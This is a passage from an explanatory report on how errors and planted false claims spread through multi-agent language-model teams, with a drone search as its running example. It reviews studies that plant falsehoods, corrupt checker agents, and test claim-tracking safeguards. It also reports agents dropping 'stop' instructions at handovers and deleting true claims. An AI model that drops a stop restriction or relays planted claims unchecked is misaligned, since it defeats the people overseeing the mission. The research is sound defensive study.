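*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) supports the general pattern. In its simulations of agents under attack, unsupported claims spread furthest in networks with a few highly connected hubs and least in rings, where each agent has only a couple of neighbours.

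A shared record can remove much of this protection. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, every agent could search the same collection of articles, whoever its neighbours were, and for most models the final acceptance rates were similar in all three team structures. In the valley search, the shared table likewise carries drone 2's false entry to the other agents even if the orchestrator doesn't repeat it. The low figures for subordinates therefore apply best to teams in which the hub controls what the others read.

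### Correcting a false statement late

A false statement may also become harder to remove as agents build on it. Xie and colleagues call this consensus inertia, but their measurements don't really test it. They corrected the error at different steps of a workflow and counted the rounds of wrong material that had built up by then: 1.0 at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. More wrong material will nearly always have built up by the time of a later correction. They don't report whether the later corrections were less successful.

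Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, come closer to a test. In their chain, one agent extracts figures from company filings, a second calculates changes and ratios, a third writes a report and a fourth reviews it. They altered 346 figures right after the first agent finished. GPT-4o, judging without access to the filings, flagged 72% of the false figures at that stage but only 51% in the final report. By then, the later agents might have turned a false cost figure into a percentage increase and explained the increase by reference to supply chains.

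The researchers then added software that compared the figures with the source data. When it ran at every handover, 16.2% of the false figures survived to the end, compared with 58.4% when it ran only after the last agent and 60.7% with no check. The final check could detect errors but had no way to correct them. The experiment therefore shows that correcting errors along the way works much better than only detecting them at the end, but it didn't test whether correcting them at the end would also work.

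The check at the first handover caught 75.4% of the false figures, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. In the valley search, the equivalent of that first check would be to check drone 2's flight track before its report enters the table. In about a third of the cases where the software caught a false figure, however, the next agent left it out but failed to put the correct one in its place.

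Removing the source of an error seems to help very little once other agents have accepted the error. Yu and colleagues tested this on only two small models. They withdrew the agent that promoted the invented claims halfway through the run, and acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that when all the agents in a group of 30 had accepted a claim, they continued to hold it after the researchers removed every permanent believer. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) also reports that honest agents may keep relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it has left.

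Corrections work better when they are sent to every agent. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 84% of honest agents accepted the claims when nobody corrected them. Adding articles that refuted the claims reduced this to 57%, and sending a correction directly to every agent reduced it to 28%. So if drone 2's agent realised its mistake, changing the row for sector 5 might not be enough, because drone 1's agent has already dropped its plan to look there and might not read the row again. Someone would have to tell drone 1's agent, and would first need to know that it had relied on the report.

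### Tracking where each claim came from

Xie and colleagues propose a safeguard that keeps a record of this kind. The software sits between the agents and does not change the team structure.

1. The software intercepts each message, and a language model splits it into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims, which also stores where each one came from and which others it depends on. Claims that follow from the record pass. Claims that contradict it fail. The rest are uncertain.
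3. The treatment of uncertain claims depends on the setting. The fast mode forwards them with a warning label. The balanced mode checks those that come from hubs and other influential agents. The strict mode checks them all, using a knowledge base and another language model.
4. If any claim fails, the software returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. After a fixed number of attempts, it deletes claims that still contradict the record.

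The researchers tested the safeguard on one framework of each structure and compared it with a simpler defence, in which each agent reviewed its own message before sending it. A result is usable if the product is finished and does not contain the false claim.

| Defence | False claim kept out of final product | Usable results | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
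| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

The averages include the plainly worded claims, which usually fail anyway. Without them, the fast mode's average drops from 89% to about 86%. Its worst result was 58%, for one kind of crafted claim in LangGraph. The improvement over self-review is still large. Agents that have already accepted a false claim are evidently poor at finding it in their own messages.

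Most of the benefit depends on blocking bad claims. When the researchers let the strict mode identify bad claims but not stop them, it kept the false claim out of only 3% of final products and still used about 35,000 tokens a run. A warning in the log or on an operator's screen would probably help as little if the agents could carry on.

The delay is a more serious obstacle for vehicles than the computing bill. Compared with self-review, the fast mode added about one minute to a whole task and the strict mode about two. The delay to a single message would be shorter. A search team could probably tolerate this, but a team following a truck might lose track of it.

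The safeguard also needs something to check claims against, which in the experiments was a knowledge base the researchers had built themselves. In the valley search, the claim that sector 5 is clear neither follows from the record nor contradicts it, so the software would class it as uncertain. The fast mode would pass it on with a label, which the other agents might ignore. The strict mode could catch the error only if it had access to drone 2's flight track. It would also delay a true report that a drone had found the hiker, since that claim is new too. A sensible rule for a search might be to pass on sightings at once but verify any report that rules out a sector, because the hiker can die if a sector is wrongly ruled out, while a false sighting only causes a detour.

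*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested a simpler method that only labels claims. Chains of five agents running on small open models passed along claims that the available evidence neither supported nor refuted. When all five agents ran on the same model and passed on plain text, 63% of the claims still had their original meaning at the end. When each claim travelled with its source, evidence, level of support and history, 97% did. At each stage, the agents preserved the complete label in 84% to 94% of outputs.

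Part of this gain may come from the format, since copying a claim into a labelled field leaves less room for rewording than summarizing it does. The method doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a false one would arrive just as intact, but the last agent would also learn that nobody had evidence for it.

Designers who want this for a drone team would have to assemble much of it themselves. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) concludes that existing systems often record sources or the tools an agent used, but few connect these records across agents. It found no benchmark that tests the whole path from evidence to final result. A drone team could start by separating first-hand evidence from repetition, as *When Truth Is Distributed* recommends. If three agents report that sector 5 is clear, the orchestrator should be able to see that all three rely on one pass by drone 2.

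## Whether later agents correct an error or repeat it

When one agent hands its work to another, the second agent can repeat an error, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these three outcomes, and experiments from 2026 found all of them. In one study, chains of three agents reduced unsupported claims by about a third. In another, an error in the shared input cut a team's accuracy from 38% to 8%. Both studies used software agents that answered questions or wrote short texts, so applying the results to drones is an inference.

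### Chains that reduced unsupported claims

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had agents write about ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, which produced 1,250 texts. Each agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote its own version. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct.

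The researchers' software split each text into single factual claims. It compared each claim with a list of reference facts, and a language model judged how likely the claim was to be unsupported. The hallucination score combines the two results into a number from 0 to 1, averaged over the claims in a text. The texts that scored 0.42 had a factual accuracy of 0.79, which the researchers measured separately, so the score is not the share of claims that were false.

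In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. The amplification factor, which is the last score divided by the first, was 0.644 for these chains and 0.837 for the two-agent chains. A factor below 1 means the score fell along the chain. Over all 750 handovers, the score fell by an average of 0.072.

Each handover also lowered factual accuracy by an average of 0.008 and the rating for coherence, completeness and usefulness by 0.017. These small losses left the three-agent chains slightly less accurate than a single agent (0.769 against 0.792). A single agent that could retrieve documents was the most accurate, at 0.815, although its hallucination score of 0.352 was higher than the chains'.

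Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims from one text to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them and weakened another 19%. It left 21% as unsupported as before, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. In about 4% of cases it overcorrected, distorting a true claim or removing it needlessly. The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy partly to these deletions and overcorrections.

### How much of the fall was correction

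Part of the fall in scores is probably due to which model wrote last. The main experiment always used the models in the same order, with LLaMA third, and LLaMA might have scored well in any position. The published averages show this order, because the score for all LLaMA texts, 0.272413, matches the score for third agents to six decimal places, and the score for all GPT-5.3 texts matches the average for first agents.

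A smaller comparison with the models in different orders helps separate the two effects. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 in first place. With GPT-5.3 in third place, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two models. Moving it from first to third therefore lowered its score by 0.08 to 0.09, a little over half of the 0.15 drop in the main experiment.

Even this part may not all be correction. The score rises when a claim is far from every reference fact, so a true but unusual detail can worsen a text's score. An agent that cuts such details lowers the score without correcting any errors.

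Cutting a true detail can be dangerous when it is a restriction. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether an instruction to stop survives a handover. It survived in all 120 cases where the sender passed it on directly, but in only 65.8% of cases where the handover put a plan or deadline first or left an approval for the next agent to resolve. In the valley search, an agent could similarly shorten "sector 5 searched along its western edge" to "sector 5 searched" without inventing anything.

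### Why a plausible error survives

The models made most of the errors in *Hallucination Cascade* on their own. The design includes runs with planted errors, but the paper gives no separate results for them. An agent revising a text has much less reason to drop a precise claim that looks right than a vague or odd one.

Singh and Pawar planted false financial figures, which became harder to detect as later agents reworked them. They also tested how well different models could detect the false figures at the start, without access to the company filings. The models detected 71% to 98% of the false percentages but only 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts. Many of the percentages were obviously implausible, whereas a cost of $71.2 billion for Boeing looks reasonable even if the true figure is $63.1 billion.

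A reviser without evidence has to judge claims by their plausibility, which explains how chains of agents can remove many unsupported claims while planted errors still get through. A false report such as "Sector 5: searched, clear" is short, precise and what the orchestrator expects, so a second agent that only tidies up reports would probably leave it unchanged.

Giving the second agent evidence helps it avoid repeating an error, but doesn't always prevent it from doing so. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a single handover. The receiving agent answered the same question from the same evidence with and without another agent's message. They tested five receiving models on five sets of tasks.

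Of the 2,667 questions that the receivers could answer correctly on their own, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after reading the sender's message. The rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and task. Some of the messages were correct, so the rate for wrong messages alone must be higher than 11.1%. In 77 of 82 cases that the researchers examined, the receiver had switched to the sender's wrong answer. Reasoning traces showed receivers citing the correct evidence but still following the sender.

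Answering before reading the message did little to protect receivers, which still gave up correct answers afterwards, and labelling the message as unverified made no measurable difference. If drones record their own judgements before reading anyone else's, as suggested earlier, the team therefore has to count those first judgements, because an agent that may revise its judgement can still be persuaded to abandon it.

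Messages from other agents often helped when the receiver would otherwise have been wrong, so ignoring them isn't a solution either. When the task was writing database queries, removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, while removing a correct one lowered it by 20.7. If a fraction *p* of the removed messages are wrong, removal raises accuracy overall only when 10.9*p* is greater than 20.7(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 66%. On a set of questions that required several documents, the threshold was 94%. An orchestrator that discards every doubtful report could therefore easily make its team less accurate.

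### When agents hear each other agree

In a chain, an agent may be the only one to revise a claim before passing it on. Agents that discuss a question can hear the same claim from several teammates and take their agreement as evidence, even if they all got it from one source. Each agent that repeats the claim then makes it look better supported to the next. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a companion paper to *Hallucination Cascade*, describes this feedback.

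Its six agents, two each on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Each agent could read what its neighbours had written in the previous round. Errors did not grow without planted false claims. The amplification factor in that case was 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another. When one agent introduced false claims in the first round, the factor was 1.28.

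The round-by-round figures show a larger increase with the planted claims, from 8.2% of claims to 14.6%, a factor of 1.78. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The two companion papers also conflict less than they first appear to, because the models' own errors shrank or stayed level in both, and the growth came from planted errors.

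Under attack, larger teams amplified errors more. The amplification factor was 1.18 for three agents and 1.61 for twelve. A checker corrupted to favor accepting unsupported claims produced a factor of 1.45, which was higher than the factor with one or two corrupted agents. A drone team that relies on a single checking agent could have the same weakness.

These experiments don't isolate agreement as the cause. That would require varying how many teammates support a claim while keeping everything else the same, as Banerjee and Moghaddas did with their temperature forecasts. The measured growth could also include agents disputing a false claim, because the scoring labels each claim as supported, hallucinated or unverifiable, with no category for a false claim that an agent quotes to reject it.

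Separating corrections from repeated errors can completely change a study's result. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier conclusion that broadcasting every agent's messages spreads errors. In a later version of the experiment, three agents planned a trip, and one of them had the wrong destination in its instructions. Broadcasting seemed to raise the hallucination rate from 0.289 to 0.554, but the language model used for scoring had also counted as hallucinations sentences in which an agent correctly pointed out that a teammate had the wrong city.

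Three other models then relabelled the outputs, separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. By this measure, broadcasting changed the rate by −0.021, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 outputs by the other two agents, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none adopted it. People have not yet checked these labels. The agents also had instructions to flag discrepancies, so other teams might do worse. Still, counting every appearance of a false statement can make a team that is correcting an error look like one that is spreading it.

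### The same question with and without an error

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, avoided much of this problem by judging final answers. They told the judge to ignore any answer that the agent quoted but rejected. They ran each question with and without a planted error, using the same models and workflow. The questions required facts from several Wikipedia articles, and a typical factual error changed a name, date or quantity.

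They tested Qwen models with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters in six workflows: a chain, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. The mesh is the closest of the six to a team of peers. The error was in the agents' shared input in some runs and reached only one agent in others.

A shared-input error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when averaged over the six workflows. A single-agent error lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The shared-input error lowered accuracy more in every combination of model and workflow. The largest drop the researchers highlight was in the 14-billion-parameter model's mesh workflow, where accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.08. In the same model's feedback workflow, accuracy fell only from 0.34 to 0.28.

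The team structure therefore matters, but the results don't show that peers are always the most vulnerable. The two workflows differ in their roles and number of steps, as well as in which agents receive each other's messages. Both also started with low accuracy on these questions, so a stronger model might behave differently.

In this study, the largest model was the most accurate in every workflow when no errors were planted, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when an error was planted in the shared input. An agent that reads a document carefully will still get a date wrong if the document gives the wrong one.

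Part of the gap between the two kinds of error exists because a shared error reaches more agents. The rest is probably because a shared error leaves no agent with a correct version to compare against. If only one agent has a false document, the others still have the original and can contradict or outvote that agent, but if all of them have the false document, their agreement is no evidence that it is right. Much of the damage from a shared-input error could occur even if the agents never exchanged a message, so the damage doesn't measure how much errors spread from one agent to another.

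Xie and colleagues planted a false notice in one agent's system instructions, and nearly all the agents adopted it. This result is also compatible with the small loss from single-agent errors, because the other agents in those teams probably had no information that contradicted the notice. Xie and colleagues also counted how many agents adopted the falsehood, whereas the Qwen experiments counted wrong final answers.

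### Predicting the damage from each agent's response

Yu, Lu and colleagues used the paired runs to build a prediction method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). REPA estimates how each agent responds, whereas the spread model of Xie and colleagues uses one adoption rate for a whole team.

1. Run a question with and without a planted error.
2. Have a language model score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. The scores cover factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.
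3. Use many such pairs to estimate how incoming messages change each agent's input, and how a change in its input affects its output.
4. For a new question, start with the measured change at the point where the error enters. Calculate the first agent's response, pass the predicted change to the next agent, and continue along the message graph. Where several messages reach one agent, add their effects.
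5. Compare the predicted change in the final output with the measured one.

In an invented example with only one kind of error, each drone's agent passes on 80% of any change in what it reads. The orchestrator gives the shared table a weight of 1 and each of the four drones' reports a weight of 0.25, then passes on half of the weighted total. If only one drone starts with a false fact, the predicted change in the orchestrator's output is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. If the false fact is in the table, it reaches the orchestrator both directly and through all four drones, so the predicted change is 0.5 × (1 + 4 × 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.9.

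REPA was good at predicting which conditions would produce the largest changes. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measurements averaged 0.84, where 1 means exactly the same order and 0 means no relationship. A simpler method that ignored the steps between the planted error and the final output averaged 0.47.

REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of the changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. The model that scored the changes also received information about the planted error, with an instruction to ignore it, which may have made the results look more consistent than they were. REPA could help a designer decide which message route to protect first, but it doesn't estimate how often a mission will fail.

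The method also has trouble representing correction. Its weights can't be negative, so a larger change in an agent's input never produces a smaller predicted change in its output. A real agent might accept a slightly wrong position but reject one that puts a drone in the sea.

Ganguly and colleagues estimate two effects for each message, one if the sender is right and one if the sender is wrong. Either effect can raise or lower the chance that the receiver is wrong. In four-agent teams running on small Qwen3 models, estimating both effects improved the ability to tell wrong final answers from right ones by about 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method has to read the receiver's answer first, so it can flag a bad decision for review but can't predict one.

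### Finding where the failure began

The agent with the most obviously bad output may only be reacting to an earlier failure. REPA estimates how much of each agent's deterioration came from the agents before it and subtracts that amount. It then treats the agent with the most remaining deterioration as the likely source of the failure.

Yu, Lu and colleagues tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model by disabling the first agent, so it produced a placeholder instead of useful work. REPA identified the source in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method based only on local changes. It also reduced the false-positive rate from 23% to 5%.

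An agent that produces nothing is easier to identify than one that confidently reports the wrong sector as clear. The test also compared each failed run with a healthy run on the same question. A drone team in flight has no healthy run of the same mission for comparison, although engineers could simulate one afterwards.

Choosing the right agent can still save work, because helping that one agent sometimes improves accuracy nearly as much as helping all of them. In a related test with disabled agents, restoring the instructions of one agent chosen by REPA raised accuracy from about 0.17 to 0.31, close to the 0.32 of teams with no disabled agents. In another test, giving retrieved documents to one selected agent used 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving them to every agent. Accuracy was 2 points lower with the 9-billion-parameter model, more than 2 points lower with the 14-billion-parameter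 model, and 4 points higher with the largest model.

### A wrong table entry and a wrong belief

Suppose drone 3's agent wrongly believes that someone has searched sector 5, while the shared table still lists it as unsearched. The agent may dismiss the warm spot at the boundary, but drone 1's agent still plans to look there on its way back, and the orchestrator won't send the team home while the table lists a sector as unsearched. The error makes drone 3 less useful, but the others can make up for it because they have a correct record.

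Suppose instead that the table wrongly shows sector 5 as clear before the mission starts, perhaps because someone copied the row from an earlier search. All five agents read the false entry, and the sector goes unchecked, as it did after drone 2's report. Asking the agents whether they agree wouldn't help, because they all rely on the same row.

The small average loss of 2 to 4 points is a poor guide to the harm drone 2's false report could do, because that report also reached every agent through the table. The other agents in the Qwen experiments still had the unaltered input, but no other agent in the valley has a separate record of sector 5. This is an inference from question-answering tasks, and the percentages can't be applied to searches.

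The inference is another reason to check reports against the drones' flight logs before the reports enter the table. The logs could also reveal a row copied from an earlier search, because they would show no flight over the sector. Without a separate record like this, more agents reading the same table would add little protection.

The question-answering agents could not retrieve the original of an altered document, but a vehicle team can send a drone back to sector 5 while it has enough battery. To do so, the team needs a reason to doubt the entry. If the row reads "drone 2 reports clear, 10% covered by camera", the orchestrator has that reason and knows where to send the next drone.

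## Five team structures compared at equal computing cost

An error can spread at every handover between agents, so a designer has to decide whether a mission needs a team of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on the same tasks. The researchers, mostly from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first tested 180 combinations of model, team structure and task. The latest version of the paper, from April 2026, covers 260.

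The study's headline finding is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while a team with a hub amplifies them by a factor of 4.4. These figures can't be failure rates, although they look like them. The study's success rates are more useful for designing a drone team, but they come entirely from software agents working with text, web pages and code.

### The teams and their computing budgets

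The four teams differ in which agents exchange messages.

- In an independent team, three agents work in parallel without communicating. An aggregator joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, a hub assigns work to three subordinates over up to five rounds and reviews what they produce.
- In a decentralised team, three peers debate for three rounds and then vote.
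- A hybrid team has a hub, but its subordinates can also message each other.

Every structure had the same tools and instructions. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. The original four benchmarks cover financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, web research and office work. The latest version adds software repair and command-line tasks.

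The researchers also meant to give every structure the same amount of computing, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Their figures suggest the teams used more. Hub teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had only a third as many successes per token, which implies they used about three times as many tokens. The step limits also differed, at 10 for a single agent and up to 45 for the three subordinates in a hub team. Extra computing is unlikely to explain why a team did worse than a single agent, but it could partly explain why a team did better.

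### Large gains in finance and large losses in planning

The table gives success rates on the two benchmarks with the largest differences, the average over the original four benchmarks, the number of reasoning turns per attempt, and the reported error amplification.

| Structure | Financial analysis | Minecraft planning | Average of four | Turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9% | 56.8% | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
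| Independent | about 55% | 17.0% | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 63.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 60.9% | 33.2% | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The Minecraft tasks are the closest to planning the steps of a mission in order. An agent has to craft an object from the materials it holds, and each step changes which materials are left. All four teams scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent, relative to the single agent's score. For the best team, the 39% loss was a fall of 22 percentage points.

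Financial analysis is easier to divide, because one agent can examine revenue while another examines costs without either waiting for the other. Hub teams succeeded 80.8% more often than a single agent, and even independent teams succeeded 57% more often. On web research and office work, peer teams did 9.2% and 5.7% better than a single agent, and hub teams did about the same.

A drone mission can contain both kinds of work. Searching nine sectors is more like the financial analysis, because a drone can search sector 4 without knowing what another has found in sector 8. Scout AI's truck demonstration was more sequential, since the ground vehicle had to reach a waypoint before the drones could take off and look for the truck. One reasonable design would have a single agent write the ordered part of the plan and hand out only the jobs that don't depend on each other. *UAV-SwarmAgent* works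 roughly like this, with one ground agent choosing the waypoints for every drone.

### Why teams did worse at planning

In one Minecraft task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a diorite wall, moved six blocks into the crafting grid and made the wall. A hub team split this into three jobs: researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting. Only the crafting job was necessary, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

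Kim and colleagues attribute such losses partly to the shared budget. If each structure has 4,800 tokens, a single agent taking 7.2 turns has about 670 per turn, a hub team taking 27.7 turns has about 170, and a hybrid team taking 44.3 turns has about 110. This explanation depends on the budgets being equal. If hub teams used three times as many tokens, they had more than 500 per turn, and a shortage of tokens for reasoning would explain much less of the loss.

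Another proposed cause is that agents have to compress what they know into messages. A single agent keeps the whole history of a task in its context, but a teammate receives only a summary, which may not mention that an earlier step used up the last plank. Drone teams would have the same problem when one vehicle's movement changes what another can do.

Teams also tend to help less when a single agent already does well. The researchers found that above a single-agent success rate of about 45%, adding agents brings little benefit or makes results worse. The software repair and command-line results mostly fit this rule. In all nine cases where a model scored below 45% alone, at least one of the four teams did better. Of the nine cases at 45% or above, a team did better in only one, GPT-5 on software repair.

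Each of those scores comes from 20 tasks and could be wrong by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The best of four scores will often beat a low single score by luck, so 17 matches out of 18 is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems. The rule also can't fully explain the planning losses. A single agent scored even higher on office work (62.9%) than on Minecraft planning, yet hub teams lost only about 1% on office work. The order of the steps probably matters too.

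Other work also finds that teamwork can hurt performance more than it helps. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models sharing a coding job did worse than one. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that models that do well alone often do worse together.

### What the figure of 17.2 measures

An earlier version of the paper defined error amplification as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, and called this the relative failure probability. The figure of 17.2 cannot be that ratio, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, and even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often (1 / 0.534). Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times the single-agent rate. The ratio for hub teams was almost exactly 1.

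The latest version separates two measures. Task-level amplification is the ratio of failure rates and ranges from about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level amplification, which the researchers obtained by analysing the tokens in execution traces (records of what the agents wrote and did during a task). They describe this measure in words but give no formula, so readers can't recompute it from the paper. One guess is that a wrong number counts again each time a later step uses it, which would produce a large figure without changing many final answers.

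The paper gives a much smaller figure for factual errors. Independent teams made 4.6% more of them than a single agent, while the other three structures made 22.7% fewer on average. A hub team could "amplify" errors 4.4 times by one measure and still make fewer factual errors than a single agent, because the two results measure different things. The factual error rate is easier to interpret.

Agents in an independent team never exchange messages, so neither measure shows one of them misleading another. When the researchers describe "unchecked propagation" in these teams, they mean that an agent's error enters the combined answer without being checked. This is not an error cascade as defined for the valley search.

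Agents that communicated were less likely to leave out a fact they needed. They did so in 11.2% of cases among peers and 8.3% with a hub, compared with 24.1% in independent teams. The extra messages in hybrid teams led to more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments (12.4%, compared with 1.8% with a hub alone).

Low trace-level amplification also didn't guarantee success. Amplification was 7.8 for peer teams and 4.4 for hub teams, yet peer teams succeeded slightly more often on average and did better at planning. Choosing the team with the lowest amplification would have been a mistake on the Minecraft tasks, where a single agent did best.

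### How often a plan fails when every part must work

Suppose four agents each contribute one part of a plan, and each part is wrong 5% of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that any error ruins the plan. All four parts are right with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the plan fails 18.5% of the time, 3.7 times each agent's error rate.

With *n* agents, the multiple cannot exceed *n*, because the chance that at least one part is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is *n* times the rate for one agent. This holds even when the errors are correlated. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives the same limit for independent agents. The independent teams in the study had three agents, so their limit would be 3, and 17.2 is more than five times that.

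The limit takes each agent's own failure rate as given. If dividing the budget makes every agent fail more often, or one agent's message misleads another, the team's failure rate can exceed *n* times that of an agent working alone. The team still can't fail more than 100% of the time, so the 1.87 in the previous calculation is a firm ceiling for that study.

If a hub catches three in four errors before they enter the plan, each part contributes an undetected error with probability 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The plan then fails with probability 1 − 0.9875⁴, or 4.9%, about the same as for one agent doing one part. Banu includes a hub of this kind and regards the published figures as consistent with the theory. The ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 is about 3.9, close to the 3.8 in this example (18.5% divided by 4.9%). This is weak support for the theory, because the published figures aren't failure probabilities.

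Only some missions need every part to succeed. If four drones each have to hold a position to relay a radio signal, one failure breaks the link, so the 18.5% chance of failure applies. In the valley search, the hiker is in only one sector, so if each drone has a 5% chance of missing someone in its own sector, the team also has a 5% chance of missing the hiker, however many drones there are.

### A hub that makes mistakes of its own

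The 4.9% is based on the assumption that the hub itself never makes an error. This is generous, because an error planted in the hub reached every agent in experiments by Xie and colleagues.

Suppose the hub catches three errors in four but also ruins 5% of plans with a wrong order of its own. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.9875⁴, or 90.3%, and fails 9.7% of the time. That failure rate is twice the rate with a hub that adds no errors, but about half the rate with no hub. The team would do as well without a hub only if the hub ruined about 14% of plans.

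The hub's benefit depends much more on how many errors it catches. If it catches only one in four and still ruins 5% of plans, the team fails 18.5% of the time, the same as with no hub. A hub might catch that few if it uses the same base model as its subordinates or has only their reports to check.

Kim and colleagues replaced the hub with a weaker model on the web research tasks, though they didn't plant errors in a hub. A team of only GPT-5 agents succeeded 34% of the time. Success fell to 21% with the small GPT-5 nano as the hub, and to 19% with GPT-5 nano as the subordinates. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with 2.0 Flash lowered success from 37% to 23% when the hub was replaced, and to 18% when the subordinates were. The researchers conclude that the subordinates' ability matters more than the hub's. But weakening the single hub lowered success by 13 points for GPT-5 and 14 for Gemini, compared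 with 15 and 19 points for weakening all three subordinates. *The Collaboration Gap* reports that pairs of agents often do better when the stronger one leads.

The comparison between hub teams and independent teams also doesn't isolate the value of a hub. The aggregator in an independent team pasted the answers together without looking for disagreements, so almost any check would have been an improvement. A majority vote or a fixed rule might have given much of the benefit without adding an agent that could mislead all the others. In a drone team, software that compares search reports with flight logs could do part of the hub's checking, and a language model's misreading of an order would not affect it.

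A team can also work without a hub. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes ScaleMAS, in which agents publish findings to a shared store and choose their own work. Its performance on the same web research benchmark kept improving as the team grew to 128 agents. The paper attributes earlier teams' poor scaling to agents reading unlimited amounts of each other's output.

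When the researchers added one failing agent to seven healthy ones, the ScaleMAS team scored 19.4%, the same as the seven scored alone. This is encouraging for a drone team that loses a vehicle. However, the failing agent only received error messages and published nothing, so it was much less dangerous than a drone that publishes a false report. Drones would also need to be assigned areas, because several drones searching the same sector leave other sectors unsearched, whereas agents that read the same web page only waste computing.

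### How well the study predicts a new case

The researchers fitted an equation that predicts a team's success from its model, structure and task. It accounted for 37% of the variation in success rates among combinations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). The first version, with four benchmarks, had reached an R² of 0.513. Using a different measure of model ability raises the latest figure to 0.413.

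The equation provides little evidence that trace-level amplification causes failure. In the first version, amplification appeared to do more harm on tasks with many tools. After the researchers added two benchmarks, the estimated effect changed sign and became statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also used a single amplification value for each team structure across all models and tasks, so the equation can't easily separate the effect of amplification from other differences between the structures.

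The evidence for the 45% threshold is also weaker than the paper suggests. The term that tests whether extra agents help less when one agent already does well is not significant at the usual 5% level in either of the researchers' two stricter statistical tests. They call the threshold their most robust result because the single-agent success rate remains significant in both tests, but that only shows that the success rate helps to predict a team's score.

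The equation seems better at ranking structures than at predicting success rates. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of the first version, Kim and Liu (2026) report that it correctly predicts the best structure for 87% of unseen tasks. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on web research with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best with each model and was wrong each time. Independent teams did slightly better than a single agent with both Gemini models, so even the ranking of the worst structure can change with the model.

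A designer could reasonably use the study to decide what to test first, but the equation can't provide a failure rate for a drone search, because a drone search differs from all six benchmarks far more than they differ from each other.

### Lost links and deadlines

None of the agents controlled a vehicle, and Kim and colleagues list robotic control among the settings that still need testing. They also didn't cut the links between agents or count late answers as failures. Lost links and deadlines both affect the choice between one agent and a team.

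A single agent that commands every drone needs a working link to each of them. If jamming cuts the link to one drone, that drone has no agent on board to change its plan. The advantage of decentralised control is that drones with their own agents can keep planning when links fail, though groups cut off from each other may assign themselves the same sector. A vehicle team might therefore need several agents even for a task on which one agent plans better.

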